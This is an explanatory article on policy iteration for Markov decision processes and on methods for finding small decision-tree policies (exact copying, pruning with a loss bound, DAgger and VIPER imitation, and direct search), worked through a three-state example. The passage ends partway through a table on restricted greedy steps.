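# Why policy iteration does not yield small decision trees, and how to compute the best small-tree policy

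## What are policy iteration and a decision tree policy?

Policy iteration is an algorithm for finding the best way to act in a problem with several steps, where each choice affects both the immediate payoff and later choices. Ronald Howard published it in 1960, and it is still a standard method in operations research and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequential decisions. Given a complete description of the problem, it returns a rule with one action for every possible situation, and no other rule has a higher average payoff.

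Policy iteration gives that rule as a table with one row for each situation, so a problem with a million situations gives a million rows. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tables are too large and unstructured for even experts in the field to understand. Some users need a rule they can understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) studies rules for rationing ventilators in a pandemic, which hospital staff must apply under stress and the public must be able to debate. A small decision tree, meaning a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, suits that purpose much better than a table. Policy iteration produces a small tree only by luck, because it picks the action for each situation separately, without checking whether the actions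 fit together into one.

### Markov decision processes

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ next, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that matters for the future.

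A policy, written π, gives an action for every state. Its return is the expected sum of the rewards that follow from the starting distribution. This sum can be infinite in a problem that never ends, and the usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. If every episode ends after a limited number of steps, γ can be 1.

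The running example is a three-state MDP. A single feature x describes the state and takes the value 1, 2 or 3. Every episode starts at x = 1 and ends within three steps, so there is no discounting. In each state, each action has one certain result.

| State | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 (start) | move to state 2, reward 0 | end, reward 4 |
| x = 2 | end, reward 6 | move to state 3, reward 0 |
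| x = 3 | end, reward 10 | end, reward 0 |

We can write a policy as three letters, which give the actions in states 1, 2 and 3 in that order. With two actions in each state, there are eight policies. Under AAA, the episode moves from state 1 to state 2 and ends there with a reward of 6. Under ABB, it passes through all three states and ends with no reward.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value function V(s) of a policy is the return it would earn if the episode began in state s. Each state's value is tied to the values of the states that can follow it, through the Bellman equation:

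V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward the policy collects there plus the discounted average value of the next state. There is one such equation per state, so an MDP with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns. Van Roy's lecture notes *Policy Iteration* (2025) show that when the problem is fully known, evaluating a policy only requires solving this system.

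For AAA, the system is easy to solve backwards. From state 3 the episode ends with a reward of 10, so V(3) = 10. From state 2 it ends with a reward of 6, so V(2) = 6. State 1 leads to state 2 with no reward, so V(1) = V(2) = 6. State 3 has a value even though no episode under AAA reaches it.

The action value Q(s, a) covers a single departure from the policy. It is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy from the next state on:

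Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Under AAA, Q(2, A) is 6, the same as V(2). But Q(2, B) is 10, because B leads to state 3 and AAA collects 10 from there. Taking B once in state 2 and then following AAA would therefore gain 4.

A policy is optimal in every state when no departure of this kind gains anything anywhere, which means that its values satisfy a second version of the equation, the Bellman optimality equation:

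V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Kinská and colleagues distinguish two standards. A policy is *optimal* if it earns the highest possible return from the start state, and *globally optimal* if it does so from every state. The goal of policy iteration is global optimality, which is more than is needed to maximize the return from the start state. In the example, AAA and AAB both return 6. They differ only in state 3, where V is 10 under AAA and 0 under AAB, and neither policy ever reaches that state. A table can store the best action for every state, but a small tree often can't represent them all, and then it matters a good deal which states the policy visits.

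### Policy iteration, step by step

The algorithm alternates between two operations:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Evaluate it: solve the Bellman equation for V, then compute Q for every state and action.
3. Take the greedy step: in every state, switch to the action with the highest Q. If the current action already ties for the highest, keep it.
4. If no state changed its action, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

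The rule about ties in step 3 prevents the algorithm from swinging back and forth forever between two equally good policies.

Starting from AAA, the evaluation gives these action values:

| State | Q(s, A) | Q(s, B) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | A |

The greedy step therefore changes AAA to ABA. Under ABA, the episode runs through all three states and ends with a return of 10, so every state has value 10. The alternative actions are worth only 4 in state 1, 6 in state 2 and 0 in state 3, so a second iteration changes nothing and the algorithm stops. ABA is the unrestricted optimum. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) calls such a solution "unrestricted" because the policy can be arbitrarily complex.

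Under BBB, a worse starting policy, the three states have values 4, 0 and 0. The greedy step switches states 2 and 3 to A but keeps B in state 1, because taking 4 immediately is better than moving to a state that currently has value 0. The resulting policy, BAA, still returns 4 because no episode visits the two states that improved. But the values are now 4, 6 and 10, which makes it worthwhile to leave state 1. The next greedy step therefore switches state 1 to A, and it also switches state 2 to B, which gives ABA.

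### Why each round improves the policy

The guarantee behind the algorithm is the policy improvement theorem. Take an old policy π with values V and Q, and a new policy π′. Suppose that in every state s the new policy's action is at least as good as carrying on with the old policy:

Q(s, π′(s)) ≥ V(s) for every s

The new policy's value is then at least V(s) in every state. If a greedy step changes none of the values, the old policy was already optimal.

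The proof extends a one-step comparison to the whole future. By assumption, taking one step with π′ from any state s and then returning to π is worth at least V(s). The assumption also holds in the next state s′, so taking a second step with π′ before returning to π does not lower the value. The same reasoning applies to every further step. After many steps, the rewards still to be collected under π are so far ahead that discounting shrinks them to almost nothing (or the episode has ended), which leaves the value of following π′ throughout. Van Roy writes this as a chain of inequalities, V ≤ T′V ≤ T′T′V ≤ …, where T′ means "take one step with π′, then collect the values that follow". The chain converges to the value function of π′.

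For the second half of the theorem, if a greedy policy has the same values as the old one, those values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. When γ is below 1, the optimal values are the only solution to that equation.

The proof needs the inequality to hold in every state the new policy can reach, which can include states the old policy never visited. ABB, for example, meets the condition relative to AAA in only two of the three states. The two policies agree in state 1, and in state 2, B has a higher action value than A, 10 against 6. But in state 3, B is worth 0, while AAA would collect 10. ABB therefore returns 0, down from 6, because B's value of 10 in state 2 was calculated on the assumption that A would follow in state 3.

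This mistake can't happen in an ordinary greedy step, which maximises Q in each state separately. Keeping the current action, whose Q equals V, is always an option, so the step never chooses an action with Q below V. Grand-Clément and colleagues use the term *rectangularity* for this freedom to choose the action in one state without restricting the choice in another. Limiting the size of a tree removes this freedom, because states that end in the same leaf must share an action. A greedy step restricted to small trees can therefore return a policy worse than the one it started from.

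Without such a limit, the theorem also explains why the algorithm stops. Every round before the last strictly raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy repeats. With n states and m actions, there are only mⁿ policies, so the algorithm takes at most mⁿ rounds. *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration (2013)* starts from this bound and derives much tighter ones. In practice, a few rounds are often enough. In Van Roy's example of a queue with room for twenty customers, the algorithm converges in six rounds.

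In the worst case, the work policy iteration requires grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions if the discount factor is fixed. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this no longer holds when the discount factor may vary with the problem. They constructed MDPs with no randomness and at most two actions per state on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states, because the successive policies count upwards in binary. An older alternative, Dantzig's rule, switches only the state that offers the largest improvement before evaluating the policy again, and it needs only polynomially many rounds on deterministic problems. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to "algorithmic anarchy", since Howard's version switches every state at the same time, each according to its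 own improvement. Both methods end at an unrestricted optimum, so Dantzig's rule saves time on these problems but does not make the final policy easier to read.

### Decision tree policies

A decision tree policy chooses an action by testing a state's features, which are numbers such as a position, the length of a queue or a patient's blood pressure. Each internal node holds a test that compares one feature with a threshold, such as x ≤ 2, and each leaf holds an action. Every state follows exactly one path, which starts at the root and takes the branch that matches each test's result until it reaches a leaf. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) defines the depth of a tree as the length of its longest path from root to leaf, which is the largest number of tests applied to any state. A tree with only one leaf and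 no tests has depth 0.

A decision tree of depth 1 has a single test. In the three-state example, only two thresholds matter. The test x ≤ 1 separates state 1 from states 2 and 3 and allows the policies AAA, ABB, BAA and BBB. The test x ≤ 2 separates state 3 from states 1 and 2 and allows AAA, AAB, BBA and BBB. AAA and BBB appear in both lists, so there are six different policies.

| Policy | Return | Smallest depth |
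|---|---|---|
| AAA | 6 | 0 |
| AAB | 6 | 1 |
| ABA | 10 | 2 |
| ABB | 0 | 1 |
| BAA | 4 | 1 |
| BAB | 4 | 2 |
| BBA | 4 | 1 |
| BBB | 4 | 0 |

ABA and BAB are the only two policies that a depth-1 tree cannot represent. In both, the action changes twice as x goes from 1 to 3, and one threshold allows only one change. A tree for ABA needs a second test. It takes A if x ≤ 1; otherwise, it takes B if x ≤ 2 and A if not. This tree has depth 2 and three leaves. The best return at depth 1 is 6, which AAA and AAB both achieve. This is 4 less than the return of the policy that policy iteration finds. Policy iteration left the set of depth-1 trees in a single greedy step, from AAA to ABA.

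In some problems, though, an optimal policy is a small tree. In Van Roy's queueing example, a server has a slow mode and a fast mode, and every policy that policy iteration produces uses the slow mode below some queue length and the fast mode from that length up. The optimal threshold is 13 customers. Such a policy is a tree of depth 1, and it results from the structure of the problem, without any limit on tree size. Kohler and colleagues give another example, a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with the single test x ≤ 1 is optimal there if it moves right when the answer is yes and down when it is no.

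Even in the grid, the size of the tree depends on how ties are broken. All four moves are equally good in the goal cell. Choosing "up" there would leave the return unchanged but increase the tree's depth to 2, because "up" is not among the best moves in any other cell. Ordinary policy iteration breaks ties without regard to tree size. It keeps the current action if that action is among the best, and otherwise chooses by a fixed order of the actions.

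### Why size matters to a reader

The usual argument for small trees goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which describes *simulatability* as one meaning of interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, and Vos and Verwer both justify their size limits on the grounds that a person can follow the decision path of a small enough tree by hand.

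Lipton himself was more guarded about trees. He observed that the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf, so "simulatable" could refer to the size of the tree or to the length of the path. By the formula that Xiong and colleagues use, a full tree of depth D has 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes. A tree of depth 2 has seven nodes, three tests and four leaves, and most people could keep the whole tree in their heads. A tree of depth 10 has 2,047 nodes. A nurse with one patient would still need only ten tests to reach an action, but an ethics board that wanted to know how the policy treats patients in general would have to read 1,024 leaves. Lipton held that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

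A tree's interpretability depends on its features as well as its number of nodes. Under Lipton's second notion, *decomposability*, each part of the model must have a plain meaning of its own. A test such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, but a test on an anonymous computed score does not, no matter how small the tree is.

Kinská and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a small tree with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Each move has a 10% chance of sliding the robot south instead. A tree that reproduces an optimal policy exactly takes 33 nodes. Leaving out choices that don't matter, such as those for positions the robot never reaches, reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss from the start state. Accepting a loss of at most 0.001 in the probability of success reduces it to five nodes, which give a plan that is easy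 to remember: go up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. A reader could perhaps find the same plan in the 33-node tree, but with more effort.

Experiments are needed to determine whether people in general find trees easier to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs (2025)* cites user studies that found trees more interpretable than linear formulas and neural networks, along with surveys that warn against accepting such beliefs without evidence. Because user studies are expensive, it proposes two substitute measurements, the time a policy takes to produce an action and the memory it occupies. For a tree, these correspond roughly to Lipton's two sizes, the length of a path and the total number of nodes. Ranking model types does not determine how large a tree can get before a reader can no longer follow it, and Vos and Verwer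 leave that limit to the user.

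## Can the optimal policy be computed first and turned into a small tree afterwards?

Policy iteration is fast, and software for fitting decision trees to labelled data has existed for decades, so the obvious plan is to solve the MDP without a size limit and compress the resulting table into a tree. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) does this for a provider of large language models that has to decide when to send queries to weaker models. It finds the policy with a dynamic program and then summarises it with decision trees.

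Computing an optimal policy first and then compressing it into a small tree works if a good policy happens to be simple and the compression method finds it. Otherwise, it can lose most of the return that a tree of the same size could achieve. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *mapping problem*, which is to find a small tree that reproduces a given policy, from the *synthesis problem*, which is to find the best policy that fits within a given tree size. Solving the first doesn't solve the second, because many policies can be optimal or nearly optimal and a solver returns only one. In the paper's experiments, some optimal policies fitted into a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy that Storm (a widely used program for solving MDPs) returned for the same problem did not fit into a tree of depth 5.

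### Why optimal policies need large trees

The most basic reason is that a solver chooses the action for each state separately and makes any improvement, however slight. Andriushchenko and colleagues show the effect in a small maze. A robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach an exit in as few steps as possible, but each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4. The best policy with a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more.

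The depth-2 policy takes a different route that avoids a staircase-shaped corner of the maze, where the best direction changes from cell to cell. If the robot slips into that corner anyway, the policy chooses poor moves there. In one cell, it pushes the robot against a wall until a slip carries it into the cell above. Policy iteration would never stop at such a policy, because it would immediately correct the move in that cell. Nothing else explains the larger tree in this example, because the optimal policy is unique and the slips let the robot reach every cell under every policy.

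In many other problems, much of the tree records choices that make no difference. When several actions are equally good, the solver picks one by an arbitrary rule, and the tree has to reproduce the resulting pattern. Kinská and colleagues give an extreme case, a model of five processes that compete for a shared resource. The goal is for process 1 to reach a certain stage, which an optimal policy achieves with probability 1 from every reachable state. A tree that copies the solver's policy has 171,373 nodes. A tree with a single node achieves the same probability by selecting one fixed action for process 1 wherever it is available and choosing at random elsewhere.

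The table also has entries for states that the policy never visits, because policy iteration optimizes the policy from every state. Andriushchenko and colleagues removed the goal states and the states that the policy could not reach before giving Storm's policies to a tree-building tool. In some cases, this alone made the trees five to ten times smaller. In one model with 212,000 states, only 376 remained after they also removed the states with just one available action.

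The last reason is that the tests may not suit the problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the children's board game Orchard as an example. The game has four fruit trees with four pieces of fruit each, and a raven that approaches whenever the die shows its picture. The players win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives. They have a choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins 63% of games. By default, the decision tree for that policy has 15 layers.

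The natural way to play Orchard depends on which tree has the most fruit left, and a test such as "apples ≤ 2" can't compare two trees. Suppose we want to know whether there are more apples than pears, with zero to four of each. Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree gives one answer for a rectangle in the grid of possible counts. Any rectangle that contains two of the five points where the counts are equal also contains a point where apples are ahead. Any rectangle that contains two of the four points where apples lead by exactly one also contains a point where they don't lead. The decision tree therefore needs at least nine leaves, although a single test comparing the two counts would answer the question.

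Volk and colleagues attribute the 15 layers to both the unsuitable tests and Storm's arbitrary choices, and report that fixing only one is not enough. When they added tests for which fruit is most plentiful and also searched over policies, they found within a minute a small decision tree that, in effect, picks from the fullest fruit tree.

### Copying the policy exactly

The tool dtControl, first published in 2020, converts a finished policy into a decision tree without loss. It treats the policy as a dataset in which each state is an example and its action is the label. If all the examples have the same label, the tool makes a leaf. Otherwise it tries the available tests, keeps the one that splits the examples into two groups with the lowest label entropy, and repeats the procedure on each group. The entropy is zero when each group contains only one label.

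In the three-state example, the tool turns the optimal policy, ABA, into a tree of depth 2, so this method produces no tree that meets a depth limit of 1.

An exact copy is the right choice when a single wrong action could cause an accident, and it is usually quick to produce. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it took less than two seconds on models with up to 10,000 states, although one model with a million states took 210 seconds. But the tool chooses one test at a time without looking ahead, so its tree may not be the smallest one even for the policy it copies. It also can't switch to a simpler policy that is just as good. Vos and Verwer ran it on a problem in which a robot crosses a 5 × 5 × 5 grid and each cell has some chance of making it disappear. The exact tree had 68 decision nodes, but a tree with seven earned the same return.

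### Pruning with a guaranteed loss

dtControl2+ε, which Kinská and colleagues published in July 2026, relaxes the demand for an exact copy. The user sets an allowed loss ε, and the tool returns a tree whose value from the start state is within ε of the optimum. It works in four stages:

1. Storm builds the model and computes the optimal value and an optimal policy.
2. The tool makes a dataset that can allow several actions in the same state.
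3. It deletes the states in which the choice matters little or not at all.
4. It fits a tree, simplifies it, and has Storm compute the value of the result. If the loss exceeds ε, it tries again with less simplification.

The second stage gives the tree more freedom, because two states can share a leaf as soon as they have one allowed action in common. A dataset that allows every optimal action is safe when the task is only to avoid certain states, but it can fail when the task is to reach one. For example, two states may each have one action that leads to the goal and one that leads to the other state. All four actions are optimal, since a detour does no harm if the next move goes to the goal. But a policy that takes the detour in both states never reaches the goal. The tool therefore allows an optimal action only if it has some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal. Where all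 actions in a state have the same value, it also allows a random choice among them, which is certain to get out of such a loop eventually.

Allowing more actions lets the system reach more states, which the tree then has to cover. As a compromise, Kinská and colleagues propose keeping the extra actions only if they never lead outside the states that Storm's policy visits.

The third stage removes a state for any of four reasons. The dataset may allow every action there, or no permitted policy may reach the state. The system may be certain to arrive at the same later state whatever it does in between. Finally, the state may have little *agency*, which is the difference between the best and the worst probability of reaching the goal from there. If a state's agency is below ε, even the worst behaviour from there lowers that probability by less than ε. Kinská and colleagues prove that these deletions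 together never cause more than the allowed loss. On average over 38 benchmark models, less than 1% of the states remained. When they deleted only the unreachable states, the trees (before pruning) were on average more than twice as large.

The fourth stage is riskier, so it needs Storm's check. The tool can stop splitting when most of the states in a group agree, and it can prune a finished tree. To prune, it tries replacing each test that has two leaves below it with a single leaf, and computes the exact value of each resulting tree. It keeps the replacement that worsens the value least, and repeats the process until every further replacement would make the loss exceed ε. When the states in a leaf disagree, a weighted vote decides the action.

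The choice of weights affects the result, as the tree for ABA shows. Only the test x ≤ 2 has two leaves below it, with B for state 2 and A for state 3. One of the tool's weightings uses the gap between a state's best and worst action, which is 4 in state 2 and 10 in state 3. With this weighting, A wins the vote, the policy becomes AAA, and the return falls from 10 to 6. With equal weights, the vote is tied, and if the tie is broken in favour of B, the policy becomes ABB and the return falls to 0. Storm would detect the loss in either case, so the tool would accept AAA only if ε were at least 4.

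For the robot on a hillside, the safe deletions reduce the tree from 33 nodes to 21, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node plan sends the robot up before it goes right, so the robot may slide back towards an obstacle several times. The check with Storm limits the loss from that risk. An older method, from 2015, had no such check built in. It ignored states that simulated runs did not visit, and when Kinská and colleagues reimplemented it, some of its trees lost more than ε.

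The guarantee covers the tree's return but not its size. Someone who can accept at most four leaves has to try different values of ε and check how large each resulting tree is. The search is also local, since pruning only merges neighbouring leaves of a tree that began as a copy of an optimal policy. In the maze, the best depth-2 policy follows a different route from the optimal policy, and merging leaves is not guaranteed to find it.

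### Imitating the policy

Imitation learning uses the optimal policy as a teacher and trains a student, here a small tree, to choose the same actions, but accepts that the copy won't be exact. It needs only a way to run the system and query the teacher for its action in a given state, not a full model, so the teacher can be a neural network.

In the simplest version, the teacher runs the system and the student learns from the recorded states and actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that this often goes wrong because a single mistake can take the student to states the teacher never visited, where it has had no training and is likely to make more mistakes. If the student errs on a fraction ε of the teacher's states (here an error rate, not the allowed loss above), the extra cost over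 T steps can be as high as T²ε. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, one error per thousand states can add a cost of up to 10 over 100 steps.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher and record each state together with the teacher's action.
2. Train a student on the records.
3. Run the student and record the states it visits, but label each one with the action the teacher would have taken.
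4. Add these records to all the earlier ones, train a new student, and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says the teacher's role in the loop is to correct the student in the situations the student actually gets into. Ross and colleagues also let the teacher take some of the actions in the early rounds, because the first students make so many mistakes that they visit states a better student would never see.

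With DAgger, the student does worse than the teacher by at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound in the example above falls from 10 to 0.1. But here ε is the error rate of the best student in the permitted class, measured on the collected states. If no small tree can match the teacher on those states, ε stays above zero however many rounds DAgger runs. Vos and Verwer likewise point out that imitation is optimal in the limit only if the student can represent everything the teacher does.

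DAgger also treats all mistakes alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, construct an MDP where this leads to the wrong choice between two simple students, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Counting mistakes favours going left, because the share of steps on which that student disagrees with the teacher shrinks towards zero as the episodes get longer, while the other student's share doesn't shrink. But going left earns nothing, and going right earns almost as much as the teacher.

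Their own method, VIPER, keeps DAgger's loop and adds information about what is at stake in each state. Before it trains a tree, it draws a new sample from the collected records, in which each state appears in proportion to

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the teacher's values. The weight is large in a state where the wrong action forfeits most of the future reward, and zero where all actions are equally good. VIPER then fits the tree with CART, a standard method that picks one test at a time, and at the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

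Bastani and colleagues found that VIPER's trees were about ten times smaller than DAgger's and achieved a perfect score on a version of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. However, they wanted trees that a computer could verify, so by "small" they meant fewer than 1,000 nodes, a limit far above what a person could take in.

When there are more than two actions, the weight can be misleading because it depends on the worst action in the state, regardless of which wrong action the tree takes. A state with one disastrous action and two nearly equal good ones gets a high weight, even if the tree would only ever confuse the two good ones. DAgger's guarantees also require a convex loss function (one with no false minima). The loss for decision trees isn't convex, so the guarantees don't carry over to trees, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, and VIPER is a heuristic in this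 setting.

### Imitation in the three-state example

No depth-1 tree reproduces ABA. Three depth-1 trees choose the same action as ABA in two of the three states, but their returns are very different.

| Policy | State where it differs from ABA | V − Q of that mistake | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| BBA | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| ABB | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Counting matching actions can't distinguish these trees, and DAgger's loop can make the result worse. In the first round the teacher visits each state once, so all three trees make one mistake. If the tie goes to AAA, the second round visits states 1 and 2 but not state 3, so the dataset then contains states 1 and 2 twice and state 3 once. ABB now has the fewest errors, because its only mistake is in state 3. ABB visits all three states, so state 3 remains the least common state in the dataset, and DAgger selects ABB in every later round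 even though it has the lowest return of all the trees.

The losses in the third column rank the three trees correctly, because each loss is exactly the difference between the optimal return of 10 and the tree's return. Bastani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) over the states that the *student* visits, using the teacher's values, equals the gap between the teacher's return and the student's. This is because, if the student acts for the first few steps and the teacher for the rest, having the student act for one more step lowers the return by V − Q for the action it takes there. When the student's turn is extended step by step to the whole episode, these losses add up to the entire gap.

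Minimising this sum over all small trees would find the best one, but the visits depend on the tree that we are looking for. VIPER instead measures the loss on states that the teacher and earlier students visited, so it can select the wrong tree even in the example. With weights of 6, 4 and 10 for the three states, it selects AAA in the first two rounds. By the third round, the dataset contains states 1 and 2 three times but state 3 only once. AAA now has a total loss of 12 and ABB a total loss of 10, so VIPER selects ABB. In the fourth round it returns to AAA. It ends up with the right tree as long as it makes the final choice among the trees from all rounds by their return.

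### An optimal action now presumes optimal actions later

Grand-Clément and colleagues raise an objection that applies to any method that takes the optimal policy as its target. They consider problems with a fixed number of periods, such as deciding about a ventilator when a patient first needs one and at two later reviews. A natural approach is to compute the best unrestricted rule for each period and then fit a tree to each rule, which they describe as projecting the optimal policy onto the set of tree policies.

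The best rule for today is only best if the best rules are also used from tomorrow on. Once trees replace those later rules, later decisions will be worse in some states, and it may no longer make sense to steer towards those states. In that case, even a tree that reproduces today's rule exactly would follow the wrong rule. Better tree-fitting software can't solve this problem, because the labels it fits come from that rule.

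A small change to the three-state example shows the effect. Suppose B in state 1 earns 7 instead of 4, and the tree can have only one leaf, so it must be AAA or BBB. The optimal policy is still ABA, with a return of 10, and it takes A in state 1 because this leads on to state 3. But a single-leaf tree that takes A in state 1 must also take A in state 2, which ends the episode with 6. BBB earns 7 immediately, so it is the better tree.

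On the teacher's states, however, VIPER's weights are 3, 4 and 10. BBB is wrong in states 1 and 3, for a total weight of 13, and AAA is wrong only in state 2, for a total of 4. State 3 contributes 10 of BBB's 13, although BBB never reaches it. Later rounds correct the error because AAA keeps adding records of states 1 and 2, but BBB's total is not lower than AAA's until the eleventh round.

### VIPER against direct search on 13 problems

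Vos and Verwer tested how much this matters by comparing VIPER with their own method, OMDT, which has no teacher and uses integer programming to search for the tree with the highest return. Both methods produced trees of depth 3, with at most eight leaves, for 13 small MDPs. VIPER's teacher was an exactly optimal policy with all of its Q values, so a poor teacher can't explain the results. The returns below are averages of three runs, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1.

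| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozenlake 4x4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Frozenlake 8x8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Frozenlake 12x12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| System administrator 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
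| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| System administrator, tree network | 128 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| Traffic intersection | 361 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After two hours, OMDT was ahead of VIPER on eight problems, tied on three, and behind on two. Vos and Verwer count the ties as wins, which gives OMDT 11.

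Imitation fails most clearly on the largest Frozenlake grid. The agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and the ice is so slippery that it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Vos and Verwer plotted the paths from 10,000 runs. The teacher often goes through the right-hand part of the grid, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But VIPER's small tree can't follow the teacher's route and stays on the left, where it has too few leaves to avoid the holes. OMDT used its leaves on the states that its own policy visits, and scored 0.68 against VIPER's 0.19.

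VIPER's gap on the XOR problem probably has a different explanation. OMDT's score of 1.00 proves that a depth-3 tree can match the unrestricted optimum, so the student was large enough. The correct action depends on two features jointly, and neither is informative by itself. Methods like CART, which choose one test at a time, are known to fit such patterns poorly. A better tree-fitting method inside VIPER might close the gap, but it would not help on the frozen lake, where the student copies moves it will never need.

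On blackjack, 3D navigation and inventory management, a tree of depth 3 can match the return of the unrestricted optimum, and VIPER found one that does. The 3D navigation result is the most informative, because dtControl needed 68 decision nodes to copy an optimal policy exactly, while VIPER reached the same return with at most seven. Imitation can therefore find a simple policy when the teacher policy's extra complexity doesn't affect the return. On the second system administrator problem, where the user must decide which crashed computer to restart, VIPER scored 0.01 higher than OMDT, a difference no larger than the standard error of OMDT's score.

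VIPER outperformed OMDT on tic-tac-toe, scoring 0.80 after about 21 seconds, while OMDT was still at 0.43 after two hours, with scores that varied widely between runs. Tic-tac-toe is by far the largest of the 13 problems, and its integer program has more than 218,000 constraints. OMDT optimises the right quantity, but it had not finished its search. The best depth-3 tree must score at least as well as VIPER's, but neither method showed how much better it could be.

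## Why does the improvement step fail when every policy must be a small tree?

Fitting a small tree to a finished policy goes wrong when the policy's choices work only if followed by later choices that the tree can't make. An obvious remedy is to impose the size limit from the start. The algorithm begins with a small tree, computes its Q values, replaces it with the small tree that scores best under those values, and repeats. Every Q value then describes a tree within the size limit.

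Ordinary policy iteration may leave a restricted class of policies as soon as it computes a greedy policy, as DeWeese and Qu (2026) note in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*. In the three-state example, this happens when it moves from AAA to ABA. If the greedy step has to stay inside the class, it loses the guarantee that made policy iteration work. It can then lower the return, cycle between policies, or stop at a poor tree when an optimal one is available.

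### The restricted greedy step

Suppose the current tree is T, with action values Q. The restricted greedy step looks at every tree T′ within the size limit and returns the one with the highest score, where

score(T′) = Σ w(s) Q(s, T′(s))

The sum runs over all states, and w(s) is a weight that says how much state s counts.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) studies a general version of this algorithm, in which the Q values may be estimates and the policy class can be anything from trees to nearest-neighbour rules. It writes the step as minimising a loss, the weighted difference between the best Q in each state and the Q of the chosen action. This selects the same tree, because the best Q in a state doesn't depend on T′. The paper also derives that, once the tests are fixed, each leaf should take the action with the highest total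 Q over the states that end there. This can differ from a majority vote, since one state where the actions' Q values differ greatly can outweigh several where they are nearly equal.

Without a size limit, an exact greedy step produces the same policies as ordinary policy iteration as long as every state has a positive weight, as Scherrer (2014) points out in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*. With a size limit, states that share a leaf must take the same action, and when their best actions differ, the weights help determine which action the leaf gets.

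Two ways of weighting the states are common, and both fail in the three-state example. One is to weight all states equally. Grand-Clément and colleagues do this in an algorithm that builds one tree per period, starting with the last. When it chooses the tree for a period, it hasn't yet chosen the earlier trees, which determine how often patients reach each state. The other is to weight each state by its visit frequency, the expected discounted number of times the current policy visits it. In *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) call this a natural adaptation of policy iteration to an incomplete class.

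### Equal weights lead to a cycle

With a weight of 1 on every state, the six depth-1 policies in the three-state example have these scores:

| Policy | Return | Score when the current tree is AAA | Score when the current tree is BBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 6 | 22 | **26** |
| AAB | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| ABB | 0 | 16 | 20 |
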